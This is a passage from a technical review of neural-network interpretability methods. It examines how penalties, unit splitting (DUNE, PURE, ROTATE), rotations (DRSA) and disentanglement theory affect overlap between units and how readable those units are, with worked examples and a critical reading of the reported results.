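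That flaw applies only if the groups are the same on every example. A layer could instead have one unit that computes the smaller of x1 and x3 and another that computes the larger. When x1 is smaller, the smaller-value unit depends only on x1 and the larger-value unit depends only on x3. When x3 is smaller, they swap. Their supports are therefore disjoint on every example without a tie. Yet the smaller of two inputs is an interaction, with totals of 1 and 0 in the test above. If the inputs are always 0 or 1, it equals the product x1 × x3.

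TANGOS computes its cosines one example at a time, so it allows units like these, whereas a penalty on attributions pooled over the dataset would not. How much this matters depends on whether training produces such units, which the prediction results don't measure.

One can also limit in advance how many inputs may interact. Tsang and colleagues (2017) detected interactions in trained networks by using the fact that interacting inputs must meet at some hidden unit. *Neural Interaction Transparency (NIT)* (Tsang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a training method. It penalizes the order of an interaction, meaning the number of inputs involved. A review published by NIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, describes this as a penalty on first-layer weights.

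The result is a *generalised additive model with interactions*, in which the prediction is a sum of functions that each take at most K inputs. With K = 2 it might be

g₁(x1, x2) + g₂(x3, x4) + g₃(x1, x3).

Each function has its own part of the network, so one can plot and inspect it separately. The third function can represent x1 × x3. But x1 now appears in two functions, so units in different parts of the network can overlap on it. NIT is meant to separate interactions rather than inputs. Its drawback is that the model can't represent interactions among more than K inputs. If K is 2, for example, it can't compute whether an odd number of three yes/no inputs are on. According to the paper, such models can perform comparably to the state of the art of the time.

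### Rewarding variance

Another option is to reward a different score. Bertolini and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the MNIST digits. This network compresses an image into a few units and then rebuilds it, and a linear classifier used the same units to identify the digit. The training loss was the rebuilding error plus the classification error, minus a multiple of the variance score, the noise score or both. To save time, they applied the scores only on every twentieth batch.

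The table shows classification accuracy, averaged over four runs, with a weight of 0.01 on either score.

| Compressed units | Neither score | Variance score | Noise score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.3% | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 93.7% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| 5 | 97.2% | 97.6% | 97.4% |
| 10 | 97.7% | 98.0% | 97.8% |

Accuracy is slightly higher in every constrained result, but the gains are about the size of the variation between runs. They are also hard to attribute to reduced overlap, because the noise score, which has nothing to do with overlap, gave the best accuracy of any setting for three units (95.1%, with a weight of 1). The variance score peaks when half the units depend on each location. That means one unit per location when there are two units, but five per location when there are ten, so the constraint then rewards a good deal of sharing.

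### More units, same number of weights

Kong and colleagues reduce overlap by changing the connections instead of the loss. They train an ordinary network almost to completion, then replace each hidden unit with two or more copies and assign each of its incoming weights to exactly one copy. The copies need extra outgoing weights, so they delete the smallest weights in the network until it has as many as it started with, and then continue training.

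If we split the hidden unit A = ReLU(x1 + x2) into two copies that each read one input, their sum is ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2). This equals A when both inputs are positive. But at x1 = 3 and x2 = −1, A is 2 and the sum is 3, so the network has to adapt after the split.

Copies of the same unit share no inputs, but copies of different units can. Suppose eight units each depend equally on every input, so that their average absolute cosine is 1. After each unit is randomly split in two, two copies from different units share half their inputs on average, and the average absolute cosine over all pairs falls to 0.47.

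The clearest test used the logical formulas described earlier, with eight clauses of four inputs each. A network with eight hidden units got 78.7% of the answers right. Splitting each unit in two at random raised this to 88.7%, and splitting so that each clause's inputs stayed together raised it to 99.4%.

Keeping a clause's inputs together helps because a single unit can then detect the whole clause. With inputs of 0 or 1, the unit ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 − 3) is on only when all four inputs are 1. If one copy has x1 and x2 and the other has x3 and x4, and both keep the constant −3, neither ever switches on. Adjusting the constants doesn't fully solve the problem, because a sum of functions of separate inputs can't represent the interaction. If eight original units are each split into random halves, the chance that no copy receives all four inputs of a given clause is about 43%, so on average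 three or four of the eight clauses have no unit that could detect them alone.

Kong and colleagues prove that random splitting probably leaves every clause with at least one suitable unit, but only if the layer is large enough. For eight clauses and copies with half the inputs, their formula gives about 41 original units as the number needed for at least a 95% chance, whereas the demonstration had eight units. Their measurements on formulas of this size also show that a low cosine between weight vectors doesn't guarantee that a split keeps together the inputs that belong together. The average cosine fell from 0.29 to 0.15 with clause-based splits and to 0.17 with random ones, although only the clause-based splits reliably keep those inputs together.

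On photographs, the benefit depended heavily on the layer's size. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. A pretrained image model supplied the inputs.

| Original hidden units | Ordinary network | After random splits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 51.3% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 65.9% |
| 16 | 69.7% | 72.8% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 77.1% |
| 128 | 79.2% | 79.3% |

With 128 units, there is almost nothing left to gain. Some of the benefit returned on harder tasks. With 25 units, random splitting added 0.2 percentage points on 40 categories and 0.9 points on 100. Trying to keep related inputs together made little difference here, perhaps because nobody knows what part of a photograph corresponds to a clause in a sentence.

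(Some of the most dramatic gains come from a different effect. In one experiment that also trained the image-processing layers, the ordinary network with eight units stayed at 1% accuracy, which is chance for 100 categories, and reached 42.3% after splits that grouped inputs by their weights. The original network had simply failed to train.)

Kong and colleagues tested whether the improvement came from less overlap or just from having more sparsely connected units. They built a version with the same number of units and weights in which the copies of a unit could share inputs. It generally did worse than the disjoint version, and with many copies it sometimes did worse than the original network. They conclude that the disjoint division matters, not just the extra units.

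But letting the copies choose inputs independently also discards trained weights. If two copies each keep a random half, a quarter of the original weights end up in neither. With four copies that each keep a quarter, 32% are lost. The disjoint version keeps nearly all of them. The comparison therefore supports giving the copies disjoint inputs, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from less overlap and how much from keeping more weights. A fairer test would assign each weight to exactly one copy, then let the copies share a few.

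### Orthogonal but not disjoint

The methods so far are meant to improve predictions. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) instead gives a condition under which a network can recover the generative factors behind its data without labels. The condition applies to the generator, the function that turns the factors into data. Each column of the generator's Jacobian lists how every feature of the data changes when one factor changes, and the condition is that these columns are orthogonal at every point.

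This statement about factors and their effects is related to TANGOS, which concerns units and their inputs. If the generator meets the condition and a network exactly reverses the generator, the network's attribution vectors are also orthogonal, at least for changes that turn one realistic input into another.

However, orthogonal directions can still overlap completely. Simon and colleagues give the example of a ball on a field, whose position can be described by coordinates x and y, or by its distance r and direction θ from some point, with x = r cos θ and y = r sin θ. A small change in r moves the ball along (cos θ, sin θ), and a small change in θ moves it along (−r sin θ, r cos θ). These directions are orthogonal because their dot product is −r cos θ sin θ + r sin θ cos θ = 0. Yet at most angles, changing either r or θ changes both x and y. At 45°, the absolute cosine, which uses the absolute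 values of the vectors' entries, is 1.

The example also shows that orthogonality can't identify the factors by itself, since both descriptions satisfy it. Simon and colleagues prove that it is enough in combination with either of two further conditions:

- the factors are statistically independent, and at most one of them has a normal distribution; or
- every factor has a limited range, and every combination of values can occur, even if some are rare.

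On a rectangular field, every combination of x and y can occur, but the largest distances r are possible only at angles θ that point towards the corners, so the second condition selects x and y. On a field shaped like a slice of a ring, it would select r and θ. In both cases, the theorem recovers the factors but not their order or scale, so a length could be in metres or on a logarithmic scale.

The proof compares two generators that produce the same data and both meet the conditions. At each point, translating one set of factors into the other means rescaling, rotating and rescaling again. If every combination of factor values can occur, each set of factors fills a box, and the translation must map corners to corners and edges to edges. Only one factor varies along an edge, and the rotation there can only reorder the factors or reverse their signs. If the rotation is the same throughout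 the box, each factor in one set must correspond to exactly one factor in the other.

To get from the edges to the interior, Simon and colleagues also assume that if changing the factors one at a time doesn't change the rotation, changing several together doesn't either. They defend this as part of what it means for factors to be separate. The assumption may be reasonable, but much of the proof depends on it, and nobody can check it by looking at a dataset because it applies to pairs of possible generators. The theorem also requires functions that are smooth in a strong sense, which rules out the kinks in ReLU networks.

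Simon and colleagues present the result as a challenge to the view that recovering factors without labels is impossible. But the impossibility theorems apply to methods that make no assumptions about how the data arose, while the new result is that recovery is possible under specific assumptions.

The experiments suggest that orthogonality helps networks recover the factors behind the data when the assumptions hold. The group trained 720 normalising flows, which are reversible networks that can compute the probability of each example, on synthetic data with three, six or nine factors. Flows with and without an orthogonality penalty fitted the data about equally well, but only those with the penalty came close to recovering the factors. They did so about as well when the factors depended on one another as when they were independent.

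The image experiments removed a source of orthogonality instead of adding one. An ordinary VAE adds independent noise to each latent unit, which earlier work had shown favours units with orthogonal effects on the rebuilt image. Replacing this noise with a more flexible kind lowered a standard disentanglement score from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3DShapes, another set of simple computer-generated images. These scores are averages over ten runs, and the ordinary VAE's scores on 3DShapes had a standard deviation of 0.30. The result fits the earlier finding that stronger disentanglement didn't make saliency maps on dSprites more separate, since orthogonal effects can fall on the same pixels.

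The two goals can diverge widely, as they do for the bar from the start of this report, whose right end is at x1 and left end at x2. Suppose its centre can be anywhere from 0 to 10 and its length from 1 to 2, in any combination. Moving the centre changes the ends by (1, 1), and lengthening the bar changes them by (½, −½), so the effects are orthogonal. Units for the two ends would also be orthogonal, but some combinations of the ends never occur, such as a right end at 10 with a left end at 0. The theorem's conditions therefore select centre and length, whose units overlap completely, while a penalty on the absolute cosine would select the two ends.

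## Splitting a trained unit by what drives it

The methods so far change what a network computes, either by adding a penalty during training or by rewiring the network and retraining it. Another approach divides individual units of a trained network into parts without changing the network's behaviour. It addresses polysemantic units, which respond to unrelated things, more than overlap between units. If a unit responds to both shaggy dogs and mazes, earlier units that detect fur probably drive its response to the dogs, and earlier units that detect repeated lines probably drive its response to the mazes. Grouping examples by which earlier units drove the response should separate the dogs from the mazes.

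In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) tried this on ResNet image classifiers and found such a dog-and-maze unit. They took the 100 images that activated a unit most strongly and, for each image, computed gradient times activation for every unit in the preceding layer. They then grouped the images by running k-means on the resulting vectors, which divides them into a preset number of groups, usually two here.

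Sorting a unit's images by attributions for that unit gave more distinct groups than sorting them by the layer's activations, as measured with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Activations reflect everything in the picture, while attributions for a single unit leave out most of what the unit isn't responding to. For example, one unit responded to vegetation on the horizon, but its images also contained boats or aeroplanes, so their activations differed although the unit was responding to the same thing.

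The groups in PURE are only labels, so they can't be used to switch off the dog half of the unit. And k-means set to two groups always returns two, even for a unit that represents only one concept.

### From groups to subunits

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) turns the groups into working parts of the network, called subunits. (An earlier version of the method was called ELUDe.) The method first runs a dataset through the network and collects the image positions where the unit is most active. The main experiment used 400,000 positions, roughly the top sixth of those sampled.

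The second step is to compute a *contribution vector* for each position. A unit's value before any nonlinear function is W · q + b, where q is the vector of the preceding layer's activations, W is the vector of the unit's weights on them, and b is a constant. Entry j of the contribution vector is Wⱼqⱼ, the contribution of unit j in the preceding layer. This is gradient times input with the preceding layer as the input, and it is exact because the sum is linear.

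Suppose a unit has weights (4, 2, 6) and no constant:

| Image | Preceding activations | Contributions | Unit's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (2¼, 2, ⅙) | (9, 4, 1) | 14 |
| Ocean | (¼, 2, 1½) | (1, 4, 9) | 14 |

The contributions distinguish the two images, although the unit's value doesn't. Dividing each contribution vector by its length removes differences in strength and leaves only the pattern, which is about (0.9, 0.4, 0.1) for the dog and (0.1, 0.4, 0.9) for the ocean.

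Next, a clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN groups vectors that lie close together. It determines the number of clusters itself and can leave stray vectors out. Each cluster is then represented by a single direction, the average of its vectors, with more weight on those that clearly belong.

The unit's incoming weights then go to the clusters by a *margin rule*. A cluster wins a weight if its entry for that weight, multiplied by a margin ρ, is still larger than every other cluster's entry. (Entries count by size, without their signs.) With ρ = 0.5, the winner's entry must be more than twice as large as any other. For the first weight, 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, which is more than 0.1, so the whole weight of 4 goes to the dog subunit. The 6 goes to the ocean subunit in the same way. Neither wins the second weight, because both entries are 0.4, so each gets half:

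- dog subunit: (4, 1, 0)
- ocean subunit: (0, 1, 6)

These add up to (4, 2, 6), and their cosine similarity is 1/(√17 × √37), or about 0.04. The subunits have the values 11 and 3 on the dog image and 3 and 11 on the ocean image, which add up to 14 in both cases. With more than two clusters, several can win a weight jointly and share it equally. If the unit has a constant, the subunits divide it in proportion to their average share of the weights.

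The last step adds the subunits together before applying any nonlinear function. This avoids the problem from the previous section, where splitting ReLU(x1 + x2) into ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) changed the network.

If the margin in this example were ρ = 0.1, neither cluster would win any weight, and the subunits would be identical copies, (2, 1, 3). DUNE tries 20 values of ρ for each unit and keeps the value that makes each subunit activate most strongly on its own cluster compared with the others.

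Any division of the weights recovers the original exactly, including (1, 2, 3) and (3, 0, 3), so exact recovery is not evidence that the subunits correspond to concepts. That correspondence needs a separate test.

### Monosemanticity against faithfulness

The usual tool for finding concepts in a layer is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), which learns a long list of features, each a direction in activation space, and approximates the layer's activations on each input as a sum of a few of them. This involves a trade-off between monosemanticity and faithfulness. Using only a few features tends to make each one easier to interpret, but the approximation leaves out part of the original activations, so the network's outputs change when it replaces them.

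Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with ten other methods, seven of them SAEs, on the last layer of DINOv2-B/14, an image network that learned without labels. DUNE split the layer's 768 units into about eight subunits each on average. They measured faithfulness by the share of the activations' variance that a method recovered (R²) and by classification accuracy afterwards. For monosemanticity they used three measures:

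- The *coherence score* takes the 100 images that activate a unit most and averages the cosine similarity between the network's own representations of them.
- For the *simulation score*, an image–text model chooses the one concept that best describes the unit. The score is the correlation, in per cent, between the activations this concept predicts and the real ones on new images.
- Three vision-language models also compared pairs of units from different methods, looking at the nine top images for each, and chose the more coherent set.

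| Method | Coherence | Simulation | Judges' win rate | R² | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 43% | 100% | 84.3% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 22.6 | 8.1 | 27% | 99.97% | 84.3% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 31.8 | 57% | 90% | 82.9% |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 33.0 | 56% | 85% | 81.3% |
| Semi-NMF | 51.2 | 25.7 | 78% | 57% | 78.3% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 67% | 100% | 84.3% |

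The other methods traded reconstruction against coherence. The JumpReLU SAE recovered almost all the variance, but its features were less coherent than the original units. Semi-NMF, which approximates activations as non-negative amounts of learned directions, got the highest ratings from the judges but lost 43% of the variance. DUNE did well on both measures, and its subunits are more monosemantic than the original units. They are still far from monosemantic, because a simulation score of 34.1 is a correlation of 0.34, which means a single concept accounts for only about 12% of the variance in a typical subunit's activation.

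DUNE also gives up sparsity in exchange for exactness. Most of the SAEs had a target of about 20 active features at a time, but DUNE leaves about 6,000 subunits with mostly non-zero values, some of them negative. Subunits of the same unit can cancel, for example at 5 and −5, so a subunit can be strongly active while its unit is at zero. Working out what the layer represents on one photograph therefore means reading through far more values with DUNE than with an SAE.

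The effect of losing variance depends on the network. In a vision transformer trained with labels, the Archetypal SAE lost 20% of the variance, but accuracy fell only from 85.1% to 84.9%.

DUNE's advantage didn't hold on every network either. The judges ranked it first at two earlier layers of DINOv2-B/14, but third of six on the larger DINOv2-L/14, where its simulation score was 30.2 against 37.2 for the Archetypal SAE. On ConvNeXtV2, a convolutional network, it scored 18.5, barely above the untouched units' 18.2, while the Matching Pursuit SAE scored 33.0.

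The results for small language models are mixed. In one layer of Gemma 3 270M, a unit that responded to both mathematical notation and everyday prose split into 24 subunits, including one for copyright notices and one for wails and howls. But on a test in which a judge had to find the odd passage among five, the subunits scored 20.8%, compared with 20% for guessing and 32.3% for the best alternative method. When Bağcı and colleagues counted a subunit as active only above 75% of its maximum, the score rose to 38.3%, which suggests that weaker activations are harder to interpret. Yet in that layer DUNE scored highest of all the methods at predicting how strongly a unit activates on new text, so the weak activations can't be pure noise.

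### What the division depends on

Extra units alone don't explain the gains. Bağcı and colleagues replaced parts of the method on DINOv2-B/14, again with about eight subunits per unit:

| How the subunits were made | Coherence | Simulation | Judges' rank of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random division of weights | 35.7 | 13.4 | 4 |
| Activation clusters, k-means | 78.6 | 27.3 | 5 |
| Activation clusters, HDBSCAN | 80.1 | 25.7 | 3 |
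| Contribution clusters, k-means | 52.7 | 35.6 | 2 |
| Contribution clusters, HDBSCAN (DUNE) | 64.9 | 34.1 | 1 |

Dividing units at random barely improved on the original units, so the contribution vectors contain useful information. The clustering algorithm seems less important, since k-means gave slightly better simulation scores but worse coherence. The margin also mattered little. In a smaller version of the experiment, using the same margin for all units gave coherence scores between 61.9 and 64.5 for every margin from 0.05 to 0.95.

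The table also shows a problem with the coherence score. The two methods based on activation clusters have by far the highest coherence because they build their directions in the same space in which the score measures similarity, yet the judges rated one of them below random division. Whenever one model is used to test whether another model's unit is monosemantic, the result depends partly on how the scoring model measures similarity. Dreyer and colleagues likewise relied on CLIP, and neither group reports ratings by people.

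A concept can get its own subunit only if it appears in the dataset and activates the unit strongly enough to be collected. By default, DUNE also requires at least 1,000 positions in a cluster, which excludes rare concepts. The unit still has weights on the inputs for excluded concepts, but those weights are assigned to subunits with other names. A "dog" subunit might therefore respond to something that never appeared in the dataset's photographs.

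**Shared earlier units.** DUNE assumes that different concepts reach a unit through different earlier units. If the second weight in the example were 20 instead of 2, the contributions would be (9, 40, 1) for the dog and (1, 40, 9) for the ocean, and their cosine would rise from 0.35 to 0.96. HDBSCAN might well put them in one cluster. Even if it kept them apart, each subunit would get half of the second weight, and the dog subunit would be 29 on the dog and 21 on the ocean. One concept could also end up with two subunits, for example if a network detects dogs sometimes by their fur and sometimes by their faces.

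Splitting units can make each one easier to name but still leave plenty of overlap in the layer. Two subunits of the same unit may share few earlier units and still overlap in the raw inputs, as units driven separately by A and B do. DUNE also splits each unit separately, so ten units that respond to dogs could yield ten dog subunits, all driven by the same earlier units. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge this redundancy and suggest pruning, though the split would then no longer be exact.

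### Removing an object from a caption

Subunits that are real parts of a network can be switched off. Bağcı and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images in words, aiming to remove one object from a caption and leave the rest. To find the subunits for a cake, they asked the model whether there was a cake in the image. They scored each subunit by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". Then they set the highest-scoring subunits to a fixed value and asked for a new caption.

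The test covered 2,955 pairs of an image and an object, with 45 combinations of how many subunits to change and how far. For each method, this is the combination with the highest product of the two rates:

| What they changed | Target object removed | Other objects kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original units | 55% | 41% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE features | 53% | 60% |
| DUNE subunits | 69% | 56% |

DUNE had the highest product, 0.39, compared with 0.32 for the SAE and 0.23 for the original units. But it also removed 44% of the other objects from the captions. A milder setting kept 67% of the other objects and removed the target 54% of the time.

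This experiment also shows that imperfect faithfulness can cause objects to be lost even when no features are changed. Passing the activations through the Archetypal SAE lost 20% of the other objects, compared with 3% for both DUNE and the untouched model.

### Turning the axes of a whole layer

*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) introduces disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), which divides the layer as a whole and so avoids producing the same part repeatedly. DRSA rotates the axes of activation space and sorts the new axes into groups, or subspaces. Rotating back recovers the original activations, so, as with DUNE, the network's output stays the same for any rotation, even a meaningless one.

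DRSA chooses the rotation by *relevance*, the amount each subspace contributes to a chosen output. If a is the list of activations and Uₖ the matrix that projects onto subspace k, its relevance is

Rₖ = (Uₖᵀa) · (Uₖᵀc).

Here c describes how the output responds to each activation. For gradient times input, c is the gradient. The relevances of all subspaces add up to a · c, the total relevance for the layer.

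In the three-unit network at (3, 1, 2, 0), A is 4 and B is 2. If the output is A + B, gradient times input assigns a relevance of 4 to A and 2 to B, even though the output here is just 2 × x1. Rotating the axes by 45° gives the coordinates (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2, with relevances of 6 and 0. The first depends only on x1 and the second only on x2, so in this case the rotation also removes the overlap. A method that looked for the directions in which activations vary most could have picked the second coordinate, which has no effect on the output.

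Chormai and colleagues applied DRSA to the "basketball" output of VGG16, an image classifier. With four subspaces, one picked out the court, and the others picked out the players' outfits, the faces and the ball. They also used such maps to find and remove cases where a classifier gets the right answer for a bad reason.

Unlike DUNE, rotation can't produce more axes than the layer has units, so if the layer is in superposition, some concepts must share an axis or spread over several. The subspaces are also specific to the output and the images used to find them, so a split that explains "basketball" may be of little use for "violin".

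### Splitting language-model units without data

DUNE and DRSA both need examples. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, a method that splits a language model's units using only the model's weights. ROTATE multiplies a unit's weight vector w by U, the matrix the model uses to turn its final state into a score for each token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. The result, z = wU, also has one score per token.

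ROTATE looks for vectors whose scores are concentrated on a few tokens. It measures this by *kurtosis*, the average fourth power of the standardised scores, minus 3. If one token in 100 scores 1 and the rest score 0, the kurtosis is 95. If two tokens score 1, it is 45, and if 50 do, it is −2. Avrahamy and colleagues had noticed that units already known to represent a single concept tended to have high kurtosis. In Llama-2-7B, the median such unit had higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen units from the same layers.

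Starting from w, ROTATE finds a reflected copy v that minimises

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of vU) + 1 − cos(v, w).

The first term rewards concentration and the rest keeps v close to the original weights. The result is called a *channel*. ROTATE then masks the tokens that stood out, so that it can't find them again, and repeats the search 50 times. Without masking, nearly every search returned the same direction.

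To test a channel, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe it and write 40 sentences that fitted the description and 40 that didn't. The channel passed if the unit was significantly more active on the fitting sentences. Across two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, 46% to 71% of channels passed, compared with 33% to 49% of features from existing SAEs and 17% to 25% of random channels. The channels clearly did better than chance, but at least 40% of them failed in three of the four layers.

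A second test measured how much of a unit's behaviour the channels cover. A judge model saw a text that activated the unit and picked the best explanation from five channel descriptions, four of them from other units. It chose the right one 49% to 60% of the time, against 20% by chance. Avrahamy and colleagues also compared their judge models with three human annotators on 50 examples per task. The models agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

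ROTATE helps most where methods based on top activations are weakest. Combining a unit's channels into one description beat a leading method of that kind in 63% to 69% of comparisons on texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation. On the 100 strongest texts, it roughly tied with another method that used both top examples and vocabulary scores. (The split needs no data, but writing the descriptions still took example texts.)

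Of the top tokens in ROTATE's channels, 97% were outside the top 200 for the original weight vector, and their median rank was about 122,000 out of 256,000. Randomly chosen tokens would also have a median rank near the middle of the list, which makes this result harder to interpret. Avrahamy and colleagues take it as evidence that the channels reveal something new instead of reshuffling the unit's top tokens, but the token lists alone are poor evidence that a unit represents these concepts. The tests with sentences are much better evidence.

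The channels also don't add up exactly to the original weights, so they can't replace the unit as DUNE's subunits can. Because ROTATE searches only for concepts that correspond to vocabulary, it would miss a unit that tracks a word's position in the text or adjusts the confidence of the model's predictions.

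## Whether less overlap makes a unit easier to interpret

Splitting a unit can make it easier to name without reducing its overlap with other units. Some users of TANGOS hope that lowering the overlap will also make units easier to name.

To test whether less overlap makes a unit easier to interpret, researchers can show a person, or a language model standing in for one, the unit's attributions or the examples that activate it most. The person or model then describes what the unit computes, or predicts which of two new examples will activate it more. "Easier" means that these descriptions and predictions are more accurate, and the claim is that they are when the unit has little overlap with the rest of its layer.

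### Fewer inputs or different inputs

Low overlap often comes together with specialisation, and it is easy to see why specialisation would help. A unit that gives a yes/no answer and depends on k yes/no inputs can compute any of 2^(2^k) functions. That is 16 functions for two inputs, 256 for three and more than four billion for five, so every input that someone can rule out shortens the list of candidates enormously. (Fewer inputs don't guarantee a readable unit, though, as the random divisions in the DUNE experiments showed.)

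A unit's formula doesn't include the number of other units that share its inputs. If we delete B and C from the three-unit network, A no longer overlaps with anything, but it is still ReLU(x1 + x2), so anyone who sees only A's attributions will find it as easy to describe as before. ReLU(x1) and ReLU(2 × x1) overlap completely, and both are trivial to interpret. If two other units each depend on 50 inputs, with none in common, they don't overlap, but both may be impossible to interpret.

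Low overlap can therefore help only indirectly. A penalty on overlap may change what the units compute, perhaps for the better. Units may also be easier to tell apart when viewing the whole layer if their maps fall in different places. Both effects are easy to confuse with the effect of specialisation, because units with fewer inputs also overlap less by chance.

### One unit in a digit classifier

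The most direct evidence comes from Jeffares and colleagues, who trained their MNIST digit classifier with and without the TANGOS penalty on the ten units in its second-to-last layer. The specialisation term had a weight of 100 and the orthogonalisation term a weight of 0.1. With the penalty, each unit's saliency map was sparse and, unlike in the ordinary network, overlapped little with the others.

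They then looked at unit 5 of the penalised network on twelve test images and proposed that it distinguishes a closed loop at the lower left of a digit from an open one. The unit was mostly strongly positive on images of 0, 2, 6 and 8, strongly negative on images of 3, 5 and 9, and weak on digits with no loop there. As a further check, they listed the weights that connect the unit to the ten digit classes:

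| Lower-left loop | Digits | Weights to those classes |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0, 2, 6, 8 | 1.09, 1.53, 0.91, 0.74 |
| Open | 3, 5, 9 | −1.59, −0.60, −1.76 |
| None | 1, 4, 7 | −0.68, −0.25, 0.35 |

All seven signs in the first two rows fit the proposal. But training tends to give a unit a positive weight to any class on which its value is positive, regardless of what it detects in those images. Therefore, the weights confirm which digits the unit separates, but not which part of a digit it uses.

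A simpler description, that the unit detects any stroke down the lower left side, fits about as well. Zeros, 6s and 8s have such a stroke, as do many 2s, while 3s, 5s and 9s mostly leave that side blank. This would also explain why the weight for 1 is more negative than the weight for 5, even though a 1 has no loop that could be left open. Adding a stroke that doesn't close a loop would distinguish the two descriptions, but Jeffares and colleagues don't report such a test.

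They judged the maps by eye and didn't ask anyone else to describe the unit or predict its response. They also didn't try to interpret a unit from the unpenalised network in the same way. The experiment is evidence that a unit in a low-overlap network can have a plausible description, but it doesn't show that such units are easier to describe than others.

It also applied both penalties at once. Jeffares and colleagues expect both to matter, and suggest that orthogonalisation alone would make units depend on separate but spurious inputs. They trained networks on tabular data with each penalty alone, but measured only their prediction error.

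### Learning a readable checklist

A medical checklist predicts "yes" if at least a set number of its items are true. *Learning predictive checklists with probabilistic logic programming* (Makhija, De Brouwer and Krishnan, 2024) trains networks to learn the items from images or medical records. Each item, or concept, is a unit with a value between 0 and 1, and someone has to work out afterwards what it stands for. The paper adds a version of the TANGOS penalty to make this easier.

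Makhija and colleagues' digit test used groups of four MNIST images. The correct answer was "yes" if at least three of four rules held: the first digit is even, the second is odd, the third is 4, 5 or 6, and the fourth is 6 or more. With two concepts per image and no penalty, the two concepts had almost identical saliency maps. With a strong penalty, one concept for the second image depended on the upper half of the picture and the other on the centre. They describe the first concept as a horizontal line or slight curve and the second as a vertical line. In their seven example images, both concepts are true only for 5, 7 and 9, the three odd digits shown.

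The examples don't include a 1 or a 3. A 1 has a vertical line but often no horizontal one, so if the descriptions are right, the first concept should be false for many 1s, even though 1 is odd. Checking this would have tested the descriptions.

The penalty also made the checklist less accurate:

| Weight on sparsity | Weight on overlap | Accuracy, two concepts per image | Accuracy, four concepts per image |
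|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95.5% | 97.2% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 93.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 92.9% | 97.0% |
| 10 | 1 | 79.3% | 78.9% |

The readable concepts came from the setting in the last row. About 20% of the examples are positive, so a checklist that always predicted "no" would be right 79.6% of the time. The penalised checklist with two concepts is more useful because it finds 98% of the positive examples, but about half of its positive predictions are wrong, compared with 17% without the penalty.

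The middle rows apply the two parts of the penalty almost separately, and either part does little harm when it is mild. Only the weight on sparsity changes between the third row and the fourth, so sparsity is responsible for the collapse. Makhija and colleagues didn't score how readable the concepts were at each setting, so one can compare the harm done by the two parts but not their benefits.

The overlap penalty is also flawed because the paper's formula uses the signed cosine, so its lowest value is −1 rather than 0. Two opposite concepts, such as "x1 + x2 is high" and "x1 + x2 is low", reach −1 even though they depend on exactly the same inputs. The code may differ from the formula, but a low penalty isn't enough to show low overlap.

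The study's best evidence for low overlap comes from hospital records, where the penalty gave overlap a weight of 10 and sparsity a weight of 0.1. The two parts of the penalty are on different scales, so their weights can't be compared directly. Without a penalty, the two concepts for diastolic blood pressure had identical attributions, and Makhija and colleagues found it very hard to explain what the network had learned. With the penalty, they could describe one heart-rate concept as false if the rate jumped at around hours 11 to 16 and true if it stayed fairly steady. They also found two distinct concepts for white blood cell count. These descriptions are based on plots of eight patients, and again the people who trained the networks also interpreted them.

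In both experiments, the penalty's clearest benefit was discouraging the network from learning the same concept twice. This helps someone reading the whole checklist of concepts, but it doesn't necessarily make any single concept simpler.

### Studies that didn't vary overlap

Other researchers have measured readability more carefully, but in experiments that changed something other than overlap.

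In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared units in image classifiers with 1,197 visual concepts, such as "cat" or "red", that people had labelled in photographs. For each unit, they marked the places where its activation was in its top 0.5% and checked them against the labelled regions. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the area common to both was more than 4% of the area covered by one or both. For units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer that people could interpret, human raters accepted 71% of the resulting labels and 91% of labels written by people.

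They then applied a random rotation to that layer, so that each new unit was a weighted sum of all 256 old ones. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced it less. As with DRSA's rotations, the network's accuracy need not change.

This is strong evidence that a layer can be just as useful for classification when its units are much harder to interpret. But Bau and colleagues didn't measure attribution overlap. Mixing 256 units probably made each one less specialised, increased their overlap and combined unrelated concepts, and any of these could explain the result. Rotation can also remove overlap, as the 45° rotation of A and B did in the DRSA example.

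Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, asked whether pairs of units are easier to interpret when added together. They gave each unit a score I, the average similarity of the five images that activate it most, and defined the *synergy* of units a and b as

I(a + b) − max(I(a), I(b)).

In a layer of 256 units, most pairs had negative synergy, meaning that adding the two units together made them harder to interpret. More interpretable units had a lower maximum synergy across partners. Klindt and colleagues take this to mean that pairing dilutes a unit that is already clear. But part of the pattern follows from the formula, which subtracts the unit's own score, so a unit with a high score would have low synergy even if I(a + b) were the same for every pair. Synergy also uses only activations, so it doesn't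 depend on which inputs the units share.

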